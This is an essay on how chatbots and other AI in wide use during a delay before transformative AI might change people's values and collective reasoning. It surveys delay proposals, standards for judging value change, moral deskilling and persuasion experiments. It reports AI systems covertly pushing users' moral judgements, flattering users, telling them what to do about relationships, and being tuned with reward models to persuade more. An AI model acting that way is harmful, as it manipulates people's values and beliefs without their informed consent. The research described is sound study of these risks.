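# How AI short of transformative would change human values and collective reasoning during a delay

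## What the question asks

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Several companies hope to build it, and researchers, executives and politicians disagree about whether to slow them down. Most of that disagreement is about safety, and whether extra time would let researchers learn to control such systems before they exist. A less familiar question is how the delay would change people. Chatbots, AI companions, AI assistants and recommender systems (the software that picks what a social media feed shows next) would remain in wide use during that time. The people who eventually built transformative AI would have lived with those systems for years, and their values and reasoning might be better or worse as a result.

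Pre-transformative AI is widely used and influential but changes society less than the industrial revolution did. A delay is extra time before anyone builds transformative AI, beyond what it would otherwise have taken. The builders are the developers and officials whose decisions shape transformative AI, along with the investors and voters who influence them. Values are what people care about and think is right, as distinct from what they believe is true. Collective epistemics is how well a society finds out what is true, spreads it and corrects its errors. A group with decent values can still make bad decisions if the society around it is wrong about the facts.

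### Why the builders might matter so much

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions, because far more people may live in the future than are alive now. This changes little for most decisions, since most effects fade and nobody can foresee the rest. Many longtermists think transformative AI is an exception, because it could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humans. It could also give whoever directs it enough power to make their choices last. Goals built into AI systems might long outlive the people who chose them, because engineers can copy the systems exactly, whereas people die and institutions change.

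The builders' judgement matters because AI might cause a catastrophe, and their values matter because it might bring lasting power. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) relays an objection to slowing AI from the blogger Scott Alexander that involves both concerns. The objection is that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will get there first, and the world will then depend on their competence and inherit their values. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder argument that doesn't require longtermism. He argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

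The claim about lasting values is more speculative than the claim about judgement because it assumes that one group's choices can become fixed before anyone else revises them. If power stays spread out and later generations can still revise those choices, a few years' damage to the builders' values would probably fade, as most historical influences do. The remaining worry would be that people who reason worse make an irreversible mistake.

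### The exposure argument

The argument that a delay could change who builds transformative AI, by changing what the builders are like, runs as follows:

1. A delay adds years in which people live with pre-transformative AI.
2. Those years change people's values and their ability to reason together.
3. The changed people go on to build transformative AI, or to choose, fund and regulate those who do.
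4. The builders' values and judgement make a lasting difference to how transformative AI turns out.

So a delay may hand transformative AI to worse hands than it would otherwise have reached, or to better ones.

The four steps of the argument don't establish whether AI would improve or worsen people's values and reasoning. A chatbot that flatters one user may talk another out of a false belief, and either effect could be larger. Calling a change "worse" also requires a standard beyond agreement with the values people hold today.

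The claim that years of AI use change people is the one that experiments can test, but most of those experiments last minutes to weeks, and the argument needs changes that persist for years. The claim that the people changed in this way will build transformative AI is weaker than it looks, because engineers at a handful of companies may use AI quite differently from the public. A faster transition would also change people, perhaps more abruptly, so damage during a delay counts against the delay only where it exceeds the damage from a faster transition.

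A delay may be worth having even if AI's effect on people during it is bad. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe when transformative AI arrives, and *v* the value of the future if there is no catastrophe. Leaving aside the downsides of waiting itself, a delay is an improvement if (1 − *r*) × *v* is higher after it than before. Suppose, for illustration, that two years of safety work cut *r* from 20% to 10%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the delay is an improvement unless the builders' worsened values lower *v* by at least about 11% (1 − 0.8/0.9). Worsened judgement would also make the fall in *r* smaller, because people who reason badly will get less risk reduction out of the same two years.

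### Its place in the debate on slowing AI

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), comes closest to the argument. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Bostrom favours moving quickly to the point where developers could deploy it and then, in many cases, pausing briefly before they do. He warns that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good, and lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, might backfire.

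Many of these are political. A pause may come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. Regulation may turn into box-ticking. If calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, those who gave the warning lose credibility. Campaigning may radicalise some supporters and polarise everyone else, or provoke AI firms into uniting against their critics and sidelining their safety researchers. The work could also move to less scrupulous developers, into the military through a national security exemption, or into covert programmes run by states that signed an agreement and cheat on it. The push for a pause could sharpen geopolitical competition by drawing attention to how much the technology matters. Enforcing one could require a control apparatus that makes totalitarianism more likely, and a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. Bostrom also suggests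 that a pause could bring on a recession, after which people see the world more as a fight over fixed resources. That would also be a change in values, but one caused by the pause itself rather than by the use of AI.

One entry is an early form of the exposure argument. Bostrom writes that a pause lengthens the time in which the world faces dangers from existing AI "which more advanced AI could have helped mitigate". He means dangers in general and does not mention values. Elsewhere in the paper he considers that systems just short of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) might destabilise "our individual or collective epistemic systems". But he raises this as one of several things that could raise the death rate, and he models it only in that way. Doubling the death rate once AGI becomes available shortens the best pause only modestly.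 His calculation does not include the possibility that a society that reasons worse would launch at the wrong moment or for worse ends.

This follows from the perspective Bostrom chose. He counts the interests of people now alive and leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts all the generations who might come to exist, for later work. Most of the exposure argument's force depends on the impersonal perspective. In a footnote, Bostrom recalls his 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best from that perspective if they lower existential risk, and the exposure argument gives a reason to doubt that delays would lower that risk.

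Another entry on Bostrom's list makes the opposite point, that a pause could take away useful time with weaker AI. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may leap forward when it ends, and the world will have had no chance "to learn from and adapt to living with weaker AI systems". The two entries are compatible, since one concerns systems already on the market and the other concerns intermediate systems that people would never get to use. But anyone who cites the harm of living longer with weak AI should explain why the learning does not outweigh it.

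Unlike most problems on the list, the exposure problem would remain even if the pause were better designed. A pause with perfect verification, no cheating, no military exemption and a fixed end date would still leave people living with existing AI for longer.

Slowing AI also changes who builds it. More time lets safety researchers and regulators do more work, and it probably lets governments gain influence relative to companies. It can change which companies lead and how many follow close behind, with some risk that the most careful companies slow down the most. Delay also gives criminals more time to misuse AI and great powers more time to go to war. The exposure argument concerns only how wise and well informed the people in control of powerful AI will be when it arrives. That can change because different people take control or because the same people change.

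### Three kinds of delay

Grace separates three senses of slowing AI: reducing the speed of progress in general, shifting effort from risky work to other work, and halting some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Bostrom sorts pauses by whether they result from a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, a government moratorium, or an international agreement. The exposure argument depends more on how much AI people keep using during the delay.

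In a training pause, developers stop training more capable models but keep selling the ones they have. More people, schools and offices start using them. The models also become more useful without new training, because firms find better ways to prompt them and build products on them.

A general slowdown, which a collapse in funding might cause, holds back research, products and adoption together. Bostrom notes that chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers could all slow AI somewhat, even when legislators pass them for other reasons. People still live through the extra years, but each year they have fewer and less capable AI systems.

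Under a deployment restriction, research continues while the public waits for its results. In September 2026, Elon Musk of xAI thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The pause that Bostrom favours, after AGI exists and before its general deployment, is also a deployment restriction. Under such a restriction, laboratory staff work every day with the newest systems while the public keeps its older ones, or loses some of them if the restriction extends to products already on sale.

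The exposure argument is strongest for a training pause, because people keep using AI throughout the extra years while the more advanced AI that might have repaired some of the damage does not arrive. Firms that cannot compete on better models may also compete harder for users' time, though this is a guess about incentives, and nobody has observed it over a pause of years. But a training pause also gives users, teachers and regulators a fairly stable set of systems to study. People may learn a chatbot's weaknesses better if it stays the same for three years than if a new one appears every few months.

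Real proposals mix these kinds of delay. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, for example, combines a training pause with a deployment restriction. It would ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department sets safety rules, and would then require federal approval before anyone deploys one. The department could order dangerous systems off the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. How much exposure the bill added would depend on what officials did about ordinary chatbots.

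### How long a delay might last

The most prominent length of delay in 2026 is a year or two. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By 2026, he thought, "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). He added that pacing does not mean halting training, and that more time for public deliberation is surely a good thing. The exposure argument casts doubt on that last remark, because more time for deliberation helps less if people deliberate worse at the end of it.

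Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

The proposals of late November were more concrete and named much shorter periods. Amodei's second essay again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. It suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. It also proposed that regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay gives no values for those thresholds, so this kind of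 delay would last as long as the safety work took. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's proposed wait. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, found this absurdly little in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, once AI begins improving itself in earnest, so the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

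Longer delays have theoretical and political backing. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the wait that maximises life expectancy for people now alive. If launching at once carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. It rises to 9.4 years at a starting risk of 50% and 15.5 years at 95%. With a 99% starting risk and progress of only 1% a year, it reaches 35.5 years. The longest delay would be a permanent ban, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill has poor prospects in a Republican Congress and was still in committee in early November, but Sanders intends to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

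Between October and December, the debate produced concrete waiting periods of days to months, while a delay of a year or two remained a hope with no mechanism for achieving it. A wait of 14 days would add almost nothing to people's exposure to AI. A year or two would add something, at least if AI's effects on its users build up quickly. If a ban lasted decades, people who had grown up with pre-transformative AI would make the eventual decisions.

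### Whether the systems of 2026 are still pre-transformative

All of this assumes that transformative AI is still ahead. In January 2026, according to Semafor's summary of his view, Amodei thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. By September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Someone who accepts that description may conclude that the transition has begun and that talk of a pre-transformative period is out of date.

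The definition, however, depends on effects in the world, which lag behind abilities. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's prediction that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years but take longer to spread through society, displacing half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. It added that he has been more accurate about when capabilities arrive than about their impacts. The industrial revolution changed where most people in industrial countries lived and how they worked. As of 2026, AI has so far changed much less.

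The lag still complicates the idea of a delay. If the models of 2026 can already transform the world once firms and governments learn to use them, a training pause would not delay transformative AI. It would hold back only the stronger systems that come after, while the transformation went ahead with models already on sale. Living with those models would still change people's values and reasoning, but the change would happen during the transition, when people would also be making the decisions that mattered.

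## When AI influence makes values or reasoning worse

Suppose Marta believes eating meat is wrong. She talks with a chatbot most evenings for eight months, often about food, and by the end she has dropped the view and eats meat. Her new view might count as worse because it conflicts with the values she started with, because of how she changed her mind, or because it is further from the moral truth.

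It also matters whether her values changed at all. If the chatbot convinced her that farm animals feel no pain, she may care about suffering as much as before but have a false belief, which better evidence could undo. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this distinction with someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead this person into thinking that the forest is degraded scrubland. Or it might leave the facts alone and wear down their sense that the forest matters, until they put economic needs first without having decided to. Correcting the facts would not reverse that change in values.

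### Judging by present values

The simplest standard is to judge new values by the ones people hold now. Marta used to think eating meat was wrong, so by her original values she has got worse. A neighbour who gave up meat after talking to the same chatbot would also have got worse by his earlier values. Almost any change is a loss by this standard. The exceptions are changes that follow from the old values, as when someone who cares about consistency gives up a view that clashes with others she holds more firmly.

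Someone who thinks present values are decent, and who expects the builders' values to last, has a reason to judge this way. But some changes that most people now welcome would also have failed this standard. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, discuss contraception, which by some estimates cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%. Sex outside marriage, once considered shameful partly because of that risk, became widely accepted. This was moral decline by the older values but mostly progress by the newer ones. Danaher and Sætra don't say which judgment is right. They study what people believe about right and wrong, and leave open whether moral truth ever changes.

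Judging the change by the later values is no better. Marta approves of her new view, as people generally do, and if an AI could make anyone content with anything, every change it made would count as good by this standard.

### Judging by process

The alignment researcher Nora Ammann evaluates a change in values by how it came about, so she doesn't have to choose between the old values and the new ones. Her series of posts *The Value Change Problem* starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes to them are problematic and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to influence those changes. She concludes that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

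Ammann illustrates legitimacy with three people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts. Another joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. The third watches what a recommender system suggests and is obsessed a few weeks later. All three end up loving jazz, so the cult member's change must be objectionable because of how it happened. Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it, and the more easily they can slow, stop or redirect it. She finds the recommender case ambiguous because nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer didn't go looking for jazz, and the company designed the system mainly to make money.

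Marta's story has too little detail to judge by this standard. Perhaps she asked for the best arguments on each side, tried them out on friends and found that her old reasons did not hold up. In that case she understood what was changing her mind, a good counterargument could have stopped it, and she can endorse the change knowing how it happened. Or perhaps the chatbot agreed with each small excuse she offered, because its developer had trained it on user approval, and together the excuses changed her mind. Value corruption is a change in someone's values through a process they would reject if they understood it, so this second change would qualify if Marta would object on learning how it happened.

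*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly clear case of an illegitimate process. In this Hong Kong experiment, 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated an act above five, and for strictness if they had rated it below five. A control chatbot talked about non-moral matters. Two weeks later, 47 participants returned. The chatbot had pushed 26 of them towards strictness on at least one act, and their average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation, and to 4.7 at the follow-up. Among all 47, the push towards leniency lowered ratings from 7.5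 to 7.0, and then to 6.8.

Few people would endorse a change of mind whose direction depended only on whether their first rating was above or below five. But the experiment is small, and it measured judgements of short stories, which may change more easily than the principles behind them. Very high and very low ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate something a second time, which is the direction the chatbot was pushing. The control stories are a weak check on this, because their ratings started near the middle on average, but Teng and colleagues report other checks that rule it out. They infer that participants did not notice the push from the similar scores both chatbots got for being likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because people can like someone even when they notice that person is trying to persuade them.

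AI influence is harder to judge when the AI isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people spent up to ten minutes with a chatbot that acted as a thinking partner, without naming any values or arguing for anything. Their reported priorities still moved towards personal concerns, by 0.31 to 0.43 scale points more than those of people who saw AI material without a conversation. The effect was short-lived, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time spent reflecting. The process looks legitimate if the reflection caused the shift, but perhaps not if something in the chatbot's manner did.

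Endorsement is also an unreliable test, because people may approve of an influence at the time and regret it later. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for harmful patterns. In some, Claude declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued. Some users sent personal messages Claude had written, then regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. Severe cases were rare, with even the most common type occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got more thumbs-up ratings than usual. So the test should be whether Marta would endorse the influence later, once she understood what had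 happened.

Even considered endorsement can fail to rule out bad changes in values, since a convinced cult member endorses the cult. A commenter on Ammann's posts imagined being paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes the taker 1% more like a murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept, so a series of free choices could turn someone into a person their original self would have found horrifying. Ammann's standard also forbids some changes that look good. She accepts that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

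### Judging by moral truth

One could instead ask whether people are getting closer to correct moral views. By that test, Marta's view got worse if eating meat is wrong and improved if it is fine, whether she reasoned carefully or the chatbot tricked her. The chatbot in Hong Kong probably moved some people closer to the truth, if there is one, since it pushed strict judges towards leniency and lenient ones towards strictness.

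This standard makes sense of moral progress, which the other two struggle to do, but it needs a view on what moral truth is. Some philosophers think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. Others would instead use the views people would reach after long, well-informed reflection. That reflection may have several endpoints, depending on where people start and what they encounter along the way. Someone who accepts neither view can't apply this standard.

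Present values may also fail this standard. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what the evolutionary origins of our values might imply for AI. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that if people have their values because those values helped them reproduce, it would be a coincidence for the values to be correct as well. If that is right, protecting present values from AI may preserve mistakes, though the values that replaced them would not necessarily be better.

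*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) raises a similar worry about artificial moral assistants, AI systems meant to help people make moral decisions. An assistant that takes its principles from the user may become an echo chamber, even though it seems respectful, and it has no way to deal with a user whose principles are terrible. It could easily prevent the kind of legitimate change that Ammann wants to protect.

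Process is the most practical of the three standards for judging a delay. Researchers can check whether people knew what was influencing them, whether counterarguments still moved them and whether they approved afterwards, without first settling whether eating meat is wrong. A process in which good arguments do better than bad ones is also more likely to lead towards the truth, if there is any.

### Human values on unfamiliar inputs

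Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks human values may be much more fragile than people assume. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from. An image classifier that does well on photographs may fail on drawings, and an attacker can make it mislabel a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Dai suspects that human moral judgement has the same weaknesses. People acquired it in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range it may give essentially random answers.

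He asks what someone should do if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to be conscious. Would it be wrong to turn the game off? What if the player saved the game first but never meant to resume it, or if identical copies were running elsewhere? Few people have firm intuitions about this, and the intuitions they do have were formed by dealing with humans and animals.

If Dai is right, even AI that tries to help could corrupt people's values. It could give people power faster than they could develop morally, or offer entertainment they could not resist. When asked for moral arguments, it could produce ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive. While trying to learn what people most want, it could end up searching for the inputs on which their judgement fails. Dai had more powerful systems in mind than today's chatbots, but training a chatbot on its users' approval is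 already a weak search of this kind, because it rewards any answer they approve of, including ones they would regret approving.

Dai also worries about deliberate manipulation. A manipulator's AI can easily check whether the target now holds the desired view, but an AI defending the target has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Dai expects people with complex values and real moral doubts to fare worst. Someone certain of a simple creed can have an AI block every message that might change their mind, but someone who still hopes to learn can't do this without also blocking arguments they need. Years of heavy persuasion might then corrupt the values of the people most willing to think while leaving dogmatic people's values largely intact. Dai bases this on reasoning about incentives and offers no measurements.

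One critic thought the analogy weaker than it seems, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Another asked how someone's values could be wrong about an unfamiliar case when those values are the only standard of what they care about. Dai admitted that he had no definitive answer, but he thought that values from random extrapolation are more arbitrary than values with a long history or a good justification, and that people should not treat such values as what they really want.

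Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's safety mechanisms, and a commenter replied that reflection is the dangerous part. Someone may conclude from a grand theory that killing a class of people will bring about a golden age, despite a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from the same narrow experience as everything else, and later suggested that instinct and reflection should check each other. That seems right, and it adds a check that the process standard would lack if it covered only openness to reasons. If Marta still feels sick at the sight of a slaughterhouse after the chatbot has out-argued her, she has a reason to slow down even if she can't find the flaw in the argument.

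### Which values spread most easily

Values can also change across a society without anyone's judgement failing in this dramatic way. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) forecast a gradual and moderate decline in collective epistemics as AI became better at persuading. In a comment on that post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the underlying problem is not really about AI. Some values, which he called attractive, spread more easily than others because they are easier to argue for or outcompete their rivals. He noted that technology partly determines which values are attractive.

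People usually hope that discussion will draw them toward wiser versions of their current values. Whether it does depends on the conditions in which they discuss things, and technology changes those conditions. Christiano therefore concluded that people should care which technologies arrive and in what order, and not just accept whatever values prevail. He added that changes in values may be irreversible, because people who hold the new values will have no interest in restoring the old ones.

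Christiano found it relatively unpersuasive to argue that a few years of chatbots will have no lasting effect on values because later technologies will reshape them anyway. He thought that people may at some point start steering the future deliberately and stop their values from drifting, so the values they hold then would last. He conceded that this might take so long that the effects of today's changes would disappear first.

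Christiano also put a limit on how much drift should matter. Let a future with no drift be worth 1 and a future with drifted values be worth *d*. Preventing the drift gains 1 − *d*, and saving the drifted population from extinction gains *d*. If *d* is a half, the two are equally important. Someone who cared ten times as much about preventing drift would have to think the drifted future was worth only 1/11, or about 9%, as much as the one without drift. Christiano found a ratio that high very hard to justify given how uncertain people should be about morality. Much smaller losses from drift can still matter. In the earlier example, where a two-year delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, losing about 11% of the future's value to drift was enough to cancel the benefit.

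Danaher and Sætra give a fuller account of how technology shifts values without persuading anyone. It gives people new options and makes old ones easier or harder to choose. Anonymous comments, for instance, made it less risky to be rude, and phone cameras made it riskier for a girl in a strict religious community to break its rules in private. Technology also makes new relationships possible and changes expectations and the balance of power within existing ones. It changes how people perceive situations, and it can change moral concepts too. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to their paper, uses the example of brain death, whose moral implications became clear only alongside new medical technology.

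These cases do not fit the process standard well. Most people did not come to accept sex before marriage because of an argument, and few of them could have said that cheap contraception was changing their minds. Yet hardly anyone would call the change corrupt. Perhaps it is enough that people could later see what had caused the change and still approve of it.

### Losing moral skill

Marta might keep her view on meat and still lose moral skill. If she asks the chatbot whether to lie to her sister, how to apologise and whether a friend has treated her badly, she gets less practice at judging such things herself. Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The philosopher Vallor (2015) developed the idea in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New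 Machine Age* by analogy with machinists and artisans whose skills lost their economic value when factories automated. She argued that practical wisdom requires moral skills, so losing them would damage that wisdom as well as individual decisions.

Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills, but thought market and cultural forces were not pushing it that way. A chatbot could ask Marta what she thinks before offering an opinion, or point out whose interests she has forgotten. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* points out that someone who does the right thing on a machine's instructions has not become better at moral reasoning. This matters during a delay because the builders will have to decide what transformative AI should do, and notice if its moral advice is wrong. It might not matter if machine advice were always available and right.

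People can lose some skills without harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars once one has GPS. They count deskilling as disempowering only when someone needs the skill to see the world accurately, sense what matters to them or act on it. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputes Vallor's focus on individual character and thinks that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. For example, thoughtful doctors may still make bad decisions if their hospital's software leaves nobody with the time or authority to question a recommendation. If Hovd is right, testing individual chatbot users would miss much of the problem.

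The evidence for moral deskilling is thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual work and narrative reviews, and a few systematic reviews. It cites one quasi-experimental classroom study, which found a modest effect consistent with AI displacing human interaction and reflective work. The mechanism is plausible, since people get worse at most things they stop practising, but nobody has shown how much moral skill people would lose after a few years of asking chatbots.

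### Testing reasoning

Reasoning is easier to judge than values because we can check many of its results against the world. Four tests cover most of what matters in judging it.

- **Accuracy** is how often people's beliefs are true. Researchers can measure it by asking questions with known answers.
- **Calibration** is how well confidence matches accuracy. Of the claims that a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of, about 80% are true.
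- **Correction of errors** is how quickly people drop a false belief once good evidence against it is available.
- **Variety of views** is how many different answers and approaches remain in circulation, and how independently people arrived at them.

AI can make people more accurate while also making them overconfident. Suppose someone working alone is right 60% of the time and feels 60% sure. With a chatbot, they are right 75% of the time but feel 95% sure. They will check their answers less and take bigger risks on the quarter that are wrong.

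Variety matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If 100 people estimate something and their errors are unrelated, the error variance of their average is 1% of one person's. In general, the fraction is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of people and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If everyone consults the same model and *ρ* rises to 0.5, the figure is about 50%, so the 100 people do no better than two independent people. The group loses most of the benefit of averaging, even though each person may be more accurate than before. More variety isn't always better, though, because it can come from worse reasoning, as it would if half the people in a society denied that smoking causes cancer.

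Correcting errors is the most important of the four for a delay of several years. A society that drops false beliefs quickly will be well informed by the end even if it starts with many, but mistakes will accumulate in one that has stopped correcting itself. Danaher and Sætra argue that digital media have already made correction more difficult, because feeds show people what confirms their biases and realistic fakes make the truth harder to find. When the truth is hard to find, people may settle for reassurance or a sense of belonging, although they may also come to value truth more. If they settle for these, their values will have changed along with their reasoning, and they will have less motivation to repair either.

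## Persuasion by chatbots

Chatbots can change people's minds by arguing with them. Researchers have tested this in large studies, usually by asking people for their view on a political question, randomly assigning some of them to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then asking again. The persuasion effect is the average shift in the stated view compared with people who had no such conversation, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

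### What forecasters expected

In 2020, before good chatbots existed, Kokotajlo forecast a gradual and moderate decline in collective epistemics. He imagined companies tuning chatbots to hold the attention of millions of daily users, and someone later retraining them to promote an ideology or defend a government. Ideological groups would use such tools to keep members and win new ones. Bigger groups would have more money and data for building the tools, so he expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, with less dissent inside each. In his gloomier 2021 story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, AI propaganda improves surprisingly fast, propagandists use their audience's reactions as a training signal, and most of the internet splits into a few big camps, each with its own censorship.

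In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI researcher Beth Barnes worried that highly persuasive AI could pass on ideologies more faithfully than people do. She pointed out that followers and their children usually pick up an ideology imperfectly, which limits how far the most aggressive ones spread. AI could remove that limit. People would then have a reason to keep themselves and their children away from everyone else's AI, and the world might end up with stable authoritarianism or closed groups that can't cooperate. She guessed that this threat was about a tenth as large as the threat from AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

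Barnes doubted that a short talk with a stranger could influence people much, because evolution should have made them hard to manipulate. She expected more from AI that people spent a lot of time with, and compared its possible influence to that of a charismatic and opinionated spouse. She gave a 30% chance that a companion with this much influence would be technologically possible at least a year before AI could plan over long periods, and the same chance for an assistant that people trusted to filter their news. She gave only a 15% chance for an AI that half of people would come to trust above all other sources after talking with it, even if they had been warned that it might be lying.

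By late 2026, short conversations with chatbots had proved more persuasive than Barnes expected, at least for a while. The chatbots in the experiments mostly listed facts, a duller method than Kokotajlo had imagined. He pictured AI learning from millions of conversations how to fluster a particular kind of person and then change the subject while the doubt sank in. Training on people's reactions, as in his story, does make chatbots more persuasive, but only by a few points so far. Experiments on single conversations can't show whether ideologies are merging or becoming closed off.

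### How a chatbot persuades

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) concluded that language models could quickly and cheaply write messages about as persuasive as those written by people. For instance, messages from GPT-3 had raised Americans' support for a smoking ban or stricter gun laws by about 2–4%. People read these messages but could not reply to them.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, to find out which of these changed how persuasive it was. The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points.

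Chatbots were more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as they could. Six other strategies did less well than facts. Some did worse than the simple instruction, including deep canvassing, a technique human campaigners use to draw out a voter's own experiences, and moral reframing, which recasts a position in terms of the listener's values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, counting any claim that someone could check, whether or not it was true.

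Chatbots also became more persuasive through post-training, the stage in which developers adjust how a model answers after first training it on a huge amount of text. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 persuasive conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the conversation so far how much a reply would change the person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. It raised the effect of one small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

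Model size mattered less than post-training. Ten times the computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had post-trained them differently. If a training pause only stopped developers from building bigger models, companies and campaigns could therefore still use the more effective methods to make existing chatbots more persuasive throughout the delay.

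Tailoring the argument to the person had surprisingly little effect. Giving the model someone's starting opinion and reasons, or training it with details such as age and party, added 0.4 points on average and always less than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found the same for interactive messages, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. Hackenburg and colleagues had the larger sample, which favours their result. Neither paper tested a chatbot that had talked with someone daily for a year and knew their worries and their friends, so tailoring may still matter in the long relationships that Barnes had in mind.

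### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four later experiments that compared chatbots with human persuaders. The humans were 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten British policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Both the chatbots and the humans argued by text with members of the public, who did not know whether their partner was human.

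In conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, the ordinary workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The chatbots shifted them by about 13. Of the people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with a chatbot, compared with 24–34% after talking with a human, depending on the group. No individual human had an estimated effect above the chatbots' average.

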